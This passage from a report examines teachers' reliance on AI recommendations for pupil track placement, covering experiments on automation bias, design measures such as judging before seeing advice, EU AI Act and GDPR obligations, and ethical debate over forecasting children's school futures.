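| Well-chosen | 12 | 10 | 162 | 81% |
| Random, on average | 4.4 | 17.6 | 146.8 | 73% |
| Badly chosen | 2 | 20 | 142 | 71% |

In every row, teachers override 11 per cent of the recommendations. A fifth of all recommendations are wrong, so accepting them all would give 80 per cent accuracy. Teachers improve on that only if more than half of the recommendations they override are wrong. Even the well-chosen overrides leave 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations in place.

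It is more useful to measure the share of wrong recommendations that teachers correct (30 per cent in the first row and 5 per cent in the last) and the share of right ones that they keep (94 per cent and 88 per cent). If a school considers one kind of error worse, it should also count overrides to a higher level separately from overrides to a lower one.

These rates do not show what the advice changed, because a teacher who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter method that compares the teacher's first judgement with her final one.

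| First judgement and advice | Teacher keeps her judgement | Teacher switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| She is right, the advice is wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| She is wrong, the advice is right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

If a teacher and the AI agree from the start, we can't tell whether she relied on it. Chen and colleagues used a looser definition, counting every wrong answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By this measure, the tutors over-relied on 66 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts. But they got 52 per cent of the same kind of example wrong without AI, so the advice accounts for only about 14 of the 66 percentage points.

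### Judging before seeing the advice

The stricter method requires teachers to record a judgement before they see the advice, as Dutch teachers do before the transition test. Recording it first may also make them less likely to follow wrong advice, but the evidence is mixed.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, asked 59 education students to predict the final grades of 25 real pupils. The students had eight facts about each pupil, including earlier grades, absences and the parents' education, and a model's prediction. Half saw the model's prediction before making their own, and half made their own first and could then revise it. The order made no significant difference to their errors. When the students and the model disagreed, the average error was 0.82 points for those who predicted first and 0.99 for those who saw the model's prediction first,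 but this difference could be due to chance. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Judging first made the students less confident. Wang and colleagues see this as a drawback, but they also found that more confident students made larger errors, so losing some confidence may not be bad.

A larger experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested 240 education students. Those who judged teaching situations before seeing the AI's recommendation were less susceptible to misleading advice than those who saw the recommendation first. A third group had no AI. The first group also committed to an answer and went through a review stage, so the benefit may not have come from the order alone. Half of the recommendations were misleading, far more than a school should tolerate,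 so almost anything that made people resist the advice would have protected them from many errors. With a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the same resistance could cause more errors than it prevents.

Results from other fields also vary. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement first, or temporarily withholding information, has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three measures of this kind failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence.

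Another option is to show the advice only when it contradicts the person's first judgement. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on people who had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. They kept their first judgement 84 per cent of the time when it was right and the advice was wrong, and 41 per cent of the time when it was wrong and the advice was right. This suggests they could tell good advice from bad fairly well, though their overall accuracy was not significantly better than when they saw all the advice. The method might work less well for placement, because a teacher cannot check a prediction about a pupil's future by looking again, as people could with the photographs.

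The timing of AI advice may matter most when the advice is negative. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when the summaries were negative and came before the reviews. Shopping is very different from school placement, but the result resembles the Greek teachers' deference to harsh marks. If a school can't hide every recommendation until the teacher has made a judgment, it could at least hide the low ones, provided that teachers don't learn to assume a hidden recommendation is low.

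### Showing how uncertain the advice is

A system could show a pupil's estimated chance of completing a track instead of only naming the track. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, displaying the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. How the system words its uncertainty may matter more than the number it shows. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the exact phrase.

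In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants made medical decisions with AI advice after learning how often it was wrong. Describing the risk of error worked better than describing the level of accuracy, although being wrong in 20 per cent of cases is the same as being right in 80 per cent. A school could easily copy this, but a teacher given only a general warning still wouldn't know which recommendations are wrong, and may doubt the right ones as well.

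Schools could also ask teachers to focus on the cases where the system is least certain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy well above its usual level on the questions the model got right. It made no meaningful difference on the questions the model got wrong, where people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. The benefit was more even across the two sets when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

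A placement system could use the same approach. The teacher might rate the pupil's independence and concentration, which she knows best, while the software handles test scores and marks. Each would work without the other's result at first. Vaccaro and colleagues favour this kind of division, but found only three experiments that had set the division in advance. The average gain in those was positive but not statistically significant.

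### Explaining the advice

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons did not significantly improve either group's accuracy, and they took longer to read. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's praise did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* found that explanations add little to the benefit of AI advice, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains.

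Explanations seem to help when people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two tasks of this kind, finding the shortest route through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Participants could check a suggested route by adding up its lengths and comparing the total with another route's.

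A teacher can check the facts behind a prediction about a child's next four years, even though she cannot check the prediction directly. If the software gives 20 absences as a reason for recommending the vocational track, she can see whether the number is right and whether the child was in hospital. An explanation that lists such facts is therefore more useful than a fluent paragraph about the child's "learning profile". Such a list helps less when the facts are right but the model gives them the wrong weight.

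### Reasons for overriding, and time to think

Schools may want teachers to write down a reason whenever they override the AI, but this makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. The Dutch requirement to justify refusing a higher level seems to have a similar effect, as refusals fell sharply after it was introduced. But that rule applies only to refusing a higher level, while a general duty to justify overrides would make it harder to raise or lower the AI's advice.

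Whether that helps depends on how well teachers choose their overrides. If the duty halved both kinds of override in the earlier example, accuracy would fall from 81 to 80.5 per cent with the well-chosen overrides and rise from 71 to 75.5 per cent with the badly chosen ones. Teachers might also give up their weakest overrides first, which would be an improvement, or those whose reasons are hardest to put into words, which might not be. A school could avoid favouring either accepting or overriding the advice by asking for a short reason in both cases. None of the education experiments tested this.

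More time probably helps only if teachers use it to check something. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants spent about 6 or 7 seconds per example when they saw only the AI's verdict and 10 to 12 when they also saw explanations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which university teachers under a heavier mental load relied more on AI. The load may cause that reliance, or busy teachers may simply use AI more often. Chen and colleagues wonder whether a tired teacher would read an explanation late at night.

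### Training

Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that training must show people when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just tell them that AI can be wrong. She and her colleagues planned to test such training in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), a trial with 1,200 teachers. Half would start an eight-week course at once and the rest would wait. Those on the course would spend five weeks learning to use AI in their work. For the last three weeks, 300 of them would learn to check its output and the other 300 would learn about digital tools without AI. All would then mark invented pupils' work with AI suggestions of varying strictness. The trial was due to finish in June 2026, but the researchers had published no results by early December.

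Comparing the two groups of 300 should show whether lessons in checking add anything to general AI training. But if all the suggested marks are wrong, as in the first Greek experiment, a course that only taught teachers to distrust AI would look successful. A good test would also include correct marks and count how many of them the teachers wrongly changed.

### A second reader

A second teacher helps only if she notices errors that the first one missed. If she can see the recommendation and the first teacher's approval, she will probably miss many of the same errors. Texas prevents this in its essay marking by hiding the engine's score from the human markers. None of the education experiments above included a second teacher, so the size of the benefit in schools is unknown.

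The AI could also be the second reader. Researchers at the University of Passau compared GPT with human markers on 300 answers by economics students. They recommend that people continue to supervise marking closely and use AI as a critical second examiner. In placement, the teacher would then give her advice first and discuss with a colleague any case where the software's advice differs.

A teacher's agreement with the AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two often use the same information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they already knew. Suppose the general track initially seems as likely as not to suit a pupil. A teacher and a model then look at the same marks, and each puts the odds that it suits her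 at 2 to 1. Because both judgements rest on the same marks, the combined odds are still 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Treating the judgements as independent would wrongly raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

### Checking overrides against later results

Teachers can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out how its advice turned out. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found only 10 in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. They compared the performance of people with AI help to that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. People with AI help did 0.31 standard deviations worse when they got explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they got both, though the uncertainty range for the second figure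 includes zero. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the contrast.

Feedback on placement is slow and scarce. A teacher with 25 final-year pupils needs eight years to make 200 decisions. If she overrides 11 per cent of recommendations, that is fewer than three a year, and she learns which pupils finished only several years later. Schools would therefore have to pool their records, including the teacher's first judgement and the cases where she accepted the advice. Teachers could get faster feedback by practising on anonymised records of former pupils whose school careers are already known. This has not been tested for placement, and it would teach them to predict what happened under past advice, including any advice that was too low.

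Even a complete log, like other school records, does not show how a pupil would have done in another track. If an override moves a pupil up and the pupil fails, the log shows a mistake, but an unnecessary move down can look like a success. Teachers who learn from such a log could therefore become too cautious.

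## What does the law require when a person keeps the final decision?

In the EU, a school that lets software recommend a level for a pupil has to comply with two laws. The AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose, so a placement system must meet strict requirements even if a teacher makes every decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone, and this may include decisions where a teacher signs whatever the software recommends.

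### Which school systems are high-risk?

The AI Act allows high-risk AI systems but attaches duties to them. Its Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Four of these uses concern education. One is detecting cheating during tests, and the other three can all affect which level a pupil reaches. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment in May 2026.

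| Point in Annex III | Purpose of the system | High-risk example | Example outside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Deciding on admission, or assigning people to schools and programmes | Software that evaluates applications to a school | A chatbot that explains the admission rules |
| 3(b) | Evaluating what someone has learned | Software that proposes marks counting towards a final grade | A tool that gives feedback on pronunciation |
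| 3(c) | Assessing the appropriate level of education for someone | A tool that advises teachers whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | A tool that suggests courses to students who want to choose for themselves |

Point 3(c) describes placement advice most directly. The Commission includes in this point both progress within a school, such as moving up a year or to a higher course, and readiness for a programme the person has not yet started. A system that recommends a Dutch secondary track would probably fall under 3(c), and also under 3(a) if a school used it to assign pupils. The duties are the same under both points.

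Under 3(b), whether software is high-risk depends on how its results are meant to be used. Software that marks exercises only to give feedback is not high-risk, but it is if teachers are meant to use its reports for end-of-term grades. The Commission also excludes platforms that track pupils' progress and give teachers insights from the high-risk category. An early warning system like Wisconsin's, which flagged pupils without recommending a placement, might therefore not be subject to the duties, although a red label could change what a teacher expects of a child.

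### Why the teacher's final say does not lower the class

The provider, which is the company or body that develops a system, classifies it before selling it or putting it to use. According to the Commission, only the intended purpose determines whether a system falls under Annex III. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so it has no effect at this stage. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet.

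A provider can still claim an exemption, known as the filter, for a system that does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must perform one of four kinds of task, and placement advice does not fit any of them.

| Exempt task | The Commission's example from education | Why a placement recommendation does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by the school year applied for | Scoring or ranking pupils involves a value judgement |
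| Improving finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam for unclear wording | The system could propose a materially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging a teacher whose marks suddenly drop | The system proposes an assessment of its own |
| Preparing for an assessment | Suggesting questions a teacher could use to judge a student's readiness | The system evaluates the individual case |

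The teacher's role can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement.

The last row matters most for non-binding advice, because a vendor could argue that its software only prepares the teacher's decision. The Commission rejects that argument for systems that produce a specific recommendation about a case, because it considers their role decisive. Output may count as preparatory if it offers general information, such as the rules that apply to a case. The Commission's view overstates how much recommendations sway teachers, since Dutch teachers refused most test-based recommendations in the first years of the optional rule. It makes more sense as a rule for classification, because a provider must classify its system before anyone can know how often teachers will follow it.

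The third row limits how software can be used to check advice a teacher has already given. A system could qualify if it showed that a school's advice was unusually low compared with its past advice, and a person then properly reviewed the case. It would not qualify if it inferred criteria from old decisions and proposed another level.

A system that fits one of the four rows still loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance or likely behaviour. Estimating whether a pupil could complete a track is clearly profiling, though grouping pupils by age may not be.

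The draft applies this rule unevenly. The exempt tool that suggests questions for a teacher uses data on the student's education and work experience, which comes close to profiling. Another exempt example analyses a student's typing and mouse movements to confirm a suspicion of cheating, which seems to evaluate the student's behaviour.

The Commission considers an AI system that recommends a student's placement high-risk even when teachers or other responsible staff make the final decision and may override the recommendation because of what they know about the student. Poor design or use of the system could still put students at the wrong level and harm their long-term prospects.

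The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard writes that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December.

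Providers may also disagree about how to classify their own systems. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) held 38 interviews with providers, users and experts in five countries for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The interviews covered education and four other fields, and some people who described the same system classified it differently. The agency wants authorities to interpret the filter narrowly and to monitor how providers use it.

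### Advice for the school and advice for the family

Whether a tool is high-risk can depend on who is meant to use it. Software that recommends a level to teachers falls under 3(c), while software that helps students choose for themselves does not. This distinction is reasonable because a school has power over a pupil's placement, whereas a student can stop using the software.

But the law gives families less protection where they have more freedom to decide. In a German state where parents may refuse the school's recommendation, software that helps the school write it would still be high-risk. An app that advised the parents directly might not be, although they make the decision. The Commission's example uses only information that students supply, such as interests and career goals. An app that tested a ten-year-old and named a track might be harder to classify, especially if the school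 told families to use it.

Ordinary chatbots are hard to classify because people can use them for almost anything. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for many purposes and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

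If a chatbot's provider has clearly excluded placement advice and a school uses the chatbot for it anyway, the school may become the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The school would then have to manage the system's risks and document how it works, which few primary schools could do. It would be safer for the school to tell teachers not to ask a general chatbot which level suits a pupil.

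### Are simple models covered?

The high-risk rules apply only to AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Dutch transition test converts scores into levels using cut-offs that people set, so that step is probably not AI.

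It is disputed whether logistic regression, the method behind Klapproth's placement formula for Luxembourg, counts as AI. FRA warns that a narrow interpretation could exclude it, and that developers might relabel AI systems as traditional software to avoid the rules. The agency argues that simpler systems can perform as well as complex ones and can also discriminate. Many of the placement and early warning models that researchers have studied are this simple. A narrow definition could therefore exempt the better-understood systems and give schools a reason to prefer them.

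The GDPR does not depend on this definition. It covers any automated processing of personal data, including a fixed formula.

### The duties from December 2027

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay the high-risk duties for schools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers providers' quality management.

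| Subject | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and school | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The school must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do so. |
| Automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | The system must enable those people to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. |
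| Records (Article 26) | School | The school must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. |
| Information (Article 26) | School | The school must tell people that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | School | Before first use, the school must assess the risks to people's rights and plan oversight and complaints. |
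| Explanation (Article 86) | School | On request, the school must explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that seriously affects someone. |

These rules support good oversight but do not guarantee it. A school must give the teacher training and authority, but the Act does not require her to form her own judgement first or spend a minimum time on each child. It also sets no target for how many wrong recommendations she should catch. If a trained teacher approves every recommendation, the system remains high-risk, but an inspector might find it hard to say which duty the school has broken.

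The requirement on automation bias is especially modest. The experiments with teachers suggest that knowing about this bias may not be enough to avoid it. FRA found in its interviews that providers and users relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. It concludes that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, because the people who supervise a system can be biased too.

Six months is far too short to compare recommendations with the diplomas pupils later earn, and a school that keeps its logs for years must justify this under the GDPR. The school could remove names or limit access, but it would still need a way to link each recommendation to the pupil's later school career.

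According to *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty to assess the impact on rights applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It should therefore cover state schools and the publicly funded private schools that are common in the Netherlands. A school may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases but must update it when circumstances change. It must also send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems.

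In November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, with comments open until 15 January 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* also invites organisations to test the questionnaire on their own systems. Schools may need this help, because none of the providers or users whom FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, and none of those working in education mentioned the right to education. An assessment that covers only privacy and bias could overlook a capable child whom the system keeps out of a higher track.

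Under Article 86, a girl with vocational advice could ask what the system had recommended and how the school had used it, which a general notice would not tell her. The right also applies when a teacher made the decision based on the system's output, provided the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect and the girl believes it harms her rights. It does not entitle her to a new decision. Article 86 is outside the chapter that sets the high-risk duties, but it also applies only to high-risk systems, so families can hardly rely on it before December 2027.

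AI systems already in use before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, when the duties were originally due to start.

### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so schools already have to follow it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

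- There is a decision about them.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
- The decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Placement probably meets the third condition, because the EU's data protection authorities give access to education as an example of a significant effect in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Any dispute is more likely to be about the word "solely", because a school can point to the teacher who signed the decision.

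The Court of Justice limited this defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score, which estimated how likely the person was to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided on the loan.

The Court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

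The SCHUFA ruling applies only partly to school placement. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a school that buys software usually remains responsible for both the score and the decision, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. The ruling would apply more directly if an outside body scored pupils for many schools and the schools almost always followed its scores.

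The 2018 guidelines lead to a similar result within a single organisation. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

People can define human involvement very loosely. When England cancelled exams in 2020, Ofqual maintained that its calculated grades were not automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part, although nobody looked at individual students after the calculation.

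### A teacher who nearly always agrees

Suppose two teachers each accept 97 of 100 recommendations. One writes down her own advice for every child before she opens the software, and discusses any differences with a colleague. The other opens the software's list, approves every recommendation, and changes three levels after parents complain.

Both teachers use a high-risk system under the AI Act, so their schools have the same duties. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the first teacher probably makes real decisions and the second probably does not. The rate at which they accept the advice is not enough to establish this, and the Court has set no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. A school can defend itself far better with records of teachers' first judgements than with a list of signatures.

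The second teacher's school would need an exception to Article 22. There are three:

- **A contract makes the decision necessary.** This hardly fits compulsory schooling.
- **The person has given explicit consent.** This is doubtful when a family depends on the school and may feel unable to refuse.
- **EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.** Dutch law allows some automated decisions that a legal duty or public task makes necessary, but not if they rest on profiling.

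The GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children. The school might therefore be acting unlawfully even if the software's advice was accurate. It could solve the problem by giving the teacher enough time and information to make the decisions herself.

A family could have weaker formal rights to challenge a decision when a careful teacher makes it than when the school effectively leaves it to the AI. If Article 22 applies and the school relies on contract or consent, the family has the right to human intervention, to give its view and to contest the decision. If the school relies instead on a law that authorises automated decisions, that law must provide suitable safeguards. These rights do not apply if the teacher has really decided. The family then depends on national education law, which in the Netherlands gives parents little more than a way to complain.

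Families in the two schools also have different rights to an explanation. For automated decisions, the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Providing a formula is not enough, but it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. A school could tell a pupil that three more points in reading would have led to a recommendation for the general track. When a teacher has really made the decision with the help of AI, families will have to rely mainly on Article 86 of the AI Act.

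### The UK, South Korea and California

The UK has kept the idea behind Article 22 but made the rules less restrictive. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

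Whether a person really makes the final decision matters less in the UK than in the EU, because UK organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically. They must inform the person and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The school where the teacher approves the whole list could probably continue in England if it gave families these rights, while a Dutch school would first need an exception. But a review that parents must request may favour better-off families, as with re-marking in Texas.

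South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a class of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk class. The Korean class includes the evaluation of pupils from early childhood to secondary education, but it is unclear whether this covers advice on a pupil's future level. Companies that supply or use such systems must arrange human supervision, manage risks and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

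When the law took effect, the science ministry indicated that a system would generally fall outside the high-impact class if a person took part in the final decision. On that reading, having a teacher sign the decision could exempt a system from the duties meant to make her supervision effective. The European Commission takes the opposite view. That seems safer for placing students, because a teacher most needs to know a system's limits when she is responsible for correcting it.

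California has the most precise definition. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses from 1 January 2027 and cover significant decisions such as admission to an educational programme. They do not reach public schools, but the test could be useful anywhere. A person counts as involved only if she

1. knows how to interpret the system's output and use it for the decision,
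2. reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision.

The teacher who first judges each child meets all three conditions, but the teacher who approves the whole list fails the second, however well trained she is. A school could check most of this from its records of what information teachers opened, how long they spent on each pupil and whether they wrote down their own judgement.

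Even a person who follows the procedure in this definition can be wrong, like the Greek teachers who only partly corrected marks that were too harsh.

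## Should a child's school prospects be predicted at all?

If it is wrong to forecast a twelve-year-old's school career at all, a school that does so acts wrongly even if it meets every legal duty. The arguments on both sides depend on how a forecast affects the child and what the school would do without one.

### The forecasts that schools already make

A school that refuses AI advice still has to place its pupils, and a teacher who recommends the vocational track is predicting how a child will do there. Schools had been identifying "at-risk" pupils for decades before they used software, often with considerable bias (opinion piece, The Next Web, 2018). A school that rejects the software therefore still relies on the teacher's forecast, but can't compare it with the software's.

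That comparison could expose low expectations. *Algorithmische Alchemie* (Röhl and Kirchner, 2023) reviews research on how teachers' opinions of pupils become fixed. Some teachers sort essays by what they expect from each pupil before marking them, and staff-room conversations reinforce their existing opinions. A first name that suggests a poor family can lower a mark. Software without access to those conversations might show that a child's results are better than her reputation suggests.

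AI advice may be less independent of teachers' judgements than it looks. If the model learned from marks that teachers gave, or from the tracks they chose for earlier pupils, it will repeat their judgements. Röhl and Kirchner argue that it could increase inequality while appearing objective. This is a strong objection to a model trained on teachers' past decisions, but a much weaker one to a standardised test, which measures the child separately from those judgements.

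Software can also be consistent, giving two girls with the same marks and scores the same advice. But one of them may have spent half the year in hospital, and the software can't take that into account if the school hasn't recorded it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes this as a lasting conflict in the work of teachers, judges and social workers, who must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances. Non-binding advice is a compromise because teachers can adjust it for one child, but each adjustment gives up some consistency.

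Families without connections may gain the most from AI advice. A father who knows nobody at the school can point to an AI recommendation for havo and ask why the teacher advised vmbo. Without it, he has only his own opinion of his child. But a low recommendation would weaken his position, because the school could cite it against him. An upward-only rule like the Dutch one limits that risk. Educated parents are more likely to contest low advice, so a school would have to send the recommendation to every family, not just to those who ask.

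### The child's right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". A child cannot use some rights, such as choosing a religion or an occupation, until she grows up, but adults can violate them in advance. Feinberg calls these "rights-in-trust", because adults must keep the options open until the child can choose among them. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby, who cannot yet walk down a pavement, but cutting off the baby's legs would violate the right to do so later.

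*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) discusses how Feinberg applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Feinberg warned that an education which prepares a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others. Yet he accepted the ruling, because missing two more years of school seemed to matter little for the children and was perhaps vital to the survival of the Amish community. Bandman finds this puzzling, since losing those two years may end a child's hopes of further study.

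If a girl enters a vocational track because earlier children with similar records struggled in the general track, her choices have been narrowed by other children's results before she was old enough to make them. This objection is strongest when the model relies on family background. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) calls this "backward prediction", as opposed to prediction from what the individual has done, and warns against reading the result as a statement about one person. If a girl's forecast drops because her parents left school early, the drop describes families like hers. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) compares dropout models to the work of American researchers in the 1960s, who called minority pupils "culturally deprived" and treated them as potential dropouts.

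Millum replies that Feinberg's argument, taken seriously, would require protecting every option an adult might want, which no parent or school could do. Suppose a mother takes a job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. He loses some options, but few people would say that she violated his rights. Millum accepts that children may be entitled to a reasonable range of options, but thinks we cannot use the idea of an open future to work out which ones.

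An opponent of vocational advice therefore has to show that the vocational track leaves the particular child too few good options. This is fairly easy to show for a girl who could have finished havo, because most pupils never change track. But a girl who would have failed havo may have more options with a vocational diploma than after losing two years there.

Although the placement closes options, a forecast can also open them. Bandman prefers to speak of a child's right to develop, which includes care and guidance as well as freedom. By that standard, a school would also wrong a pupil if it could see her falling behind and did nothing. Both ideas support using forecasts to offer help or a higher track, but give much less support to using them to rule out a higher track.

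In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, such as whether they had taken honours courses or been suspended. They had over 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure typically did little better than an extremely simple one.

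Those results come from 2,121 families in large cities, with unmarried mothers over-represented. The data came from surveys rather than six years of school tests. In Zurich, records from the end of primary school predicted a pupil's next track far better than the American surveys predicted their outcomes. The American study is therefore a stronger argument against telling parents what schooling their six-year-old will eventually reach than against advising a twelve-year-old about next year.

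### Lower expectations and useful optimism

A low forecast can be self-fulfilling if a teacher who reads it gives a child easier work, or if the child's parents stop hoping for havo. Accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the forecast can discourage the effort that would have proved it wrong.

However, teachers and parents have expectations even without a forecast, and Dutch teachers' early expectations are mostly too low. A forecast lowers expectations only if it is below what the adults already believed. Suppose software rates half of a class one level higher than the teacher does and the other half one level lower. If the teacher moves a fifth of the way towards every forecast, her average expectation stays the same. If she moves a fifth of the way towards the high forecasts but three tenths of the way towards the low ones, her average expectation falls by 0.05 of a level. The second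 pattern is plausible because the Greek teachers deferred more to an AI's harsh marks than to a colleague's, so software that is right on average could still lower expectations overall.

Some would go further and say schools should be too optimistic on purpose. A girl might have a 40 per cent chance of finishing havo if her school tells her so, but work harder and have a 45 per cent chance if it tells her 60. The false forecast would then be better for her than the true one. Teachers in England who predict a grade for the pupil to aim at seem to reason this way. The Dutch cut-off study offers a weak hint of such an effect among pupils who reached the cut-off but kept their original advice.

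Overly optimistic forecasts can also harm children. Of 100 girls like the one in the example, 55 would fail after their school had told them they would probably succeed. Families who discovered the practice would also start to discount every forecast. To be generous without misleading anyone, a school can report the 40 per cent forecast and still recommend havo, because it judges a missed chance to be worse than a failed attempt. Parents can then see that value judgement and dispute it. However, if the higher number was what motivated the girl to work, the honest forecast loses that benefit.

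### Data about children

Some forecasts need a lot of personal data, as Wisconsin's early warning system did. Data that a school collects for one purpose can easily end up being used for another. Röhl and Kirchner describe Stellwerk, a test that Swiss schools introduced to see where pupils needed help. Many employers now want to see the results before they take on an apprentice, and the education authority in Zurich has to remind pupils that the test was not made for job applications. Employers might be just as interested in seeing an old forecast.

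*Children and the Data Cycle* (2017) warns that collecting data about children may replace talking to them, because it is cheaper and quicker. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a say in matters that affect them, but a school that already has a forecast for a child may not ask her what she wants.

However, useful advice does not seem to need much data. Klapproth's formula for Luxembourg used three marks and three test scores, and Cantrell and colleagues gained little from using thousands of variables. A school could restrict the software to results it already holds and ask the pupil for her own view before anyone opens the recommendation. Deleting the forecast once she has a school place would protect her privacy, but then nobody could check the advice against her later results.

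### Who answers for a wrong placement?

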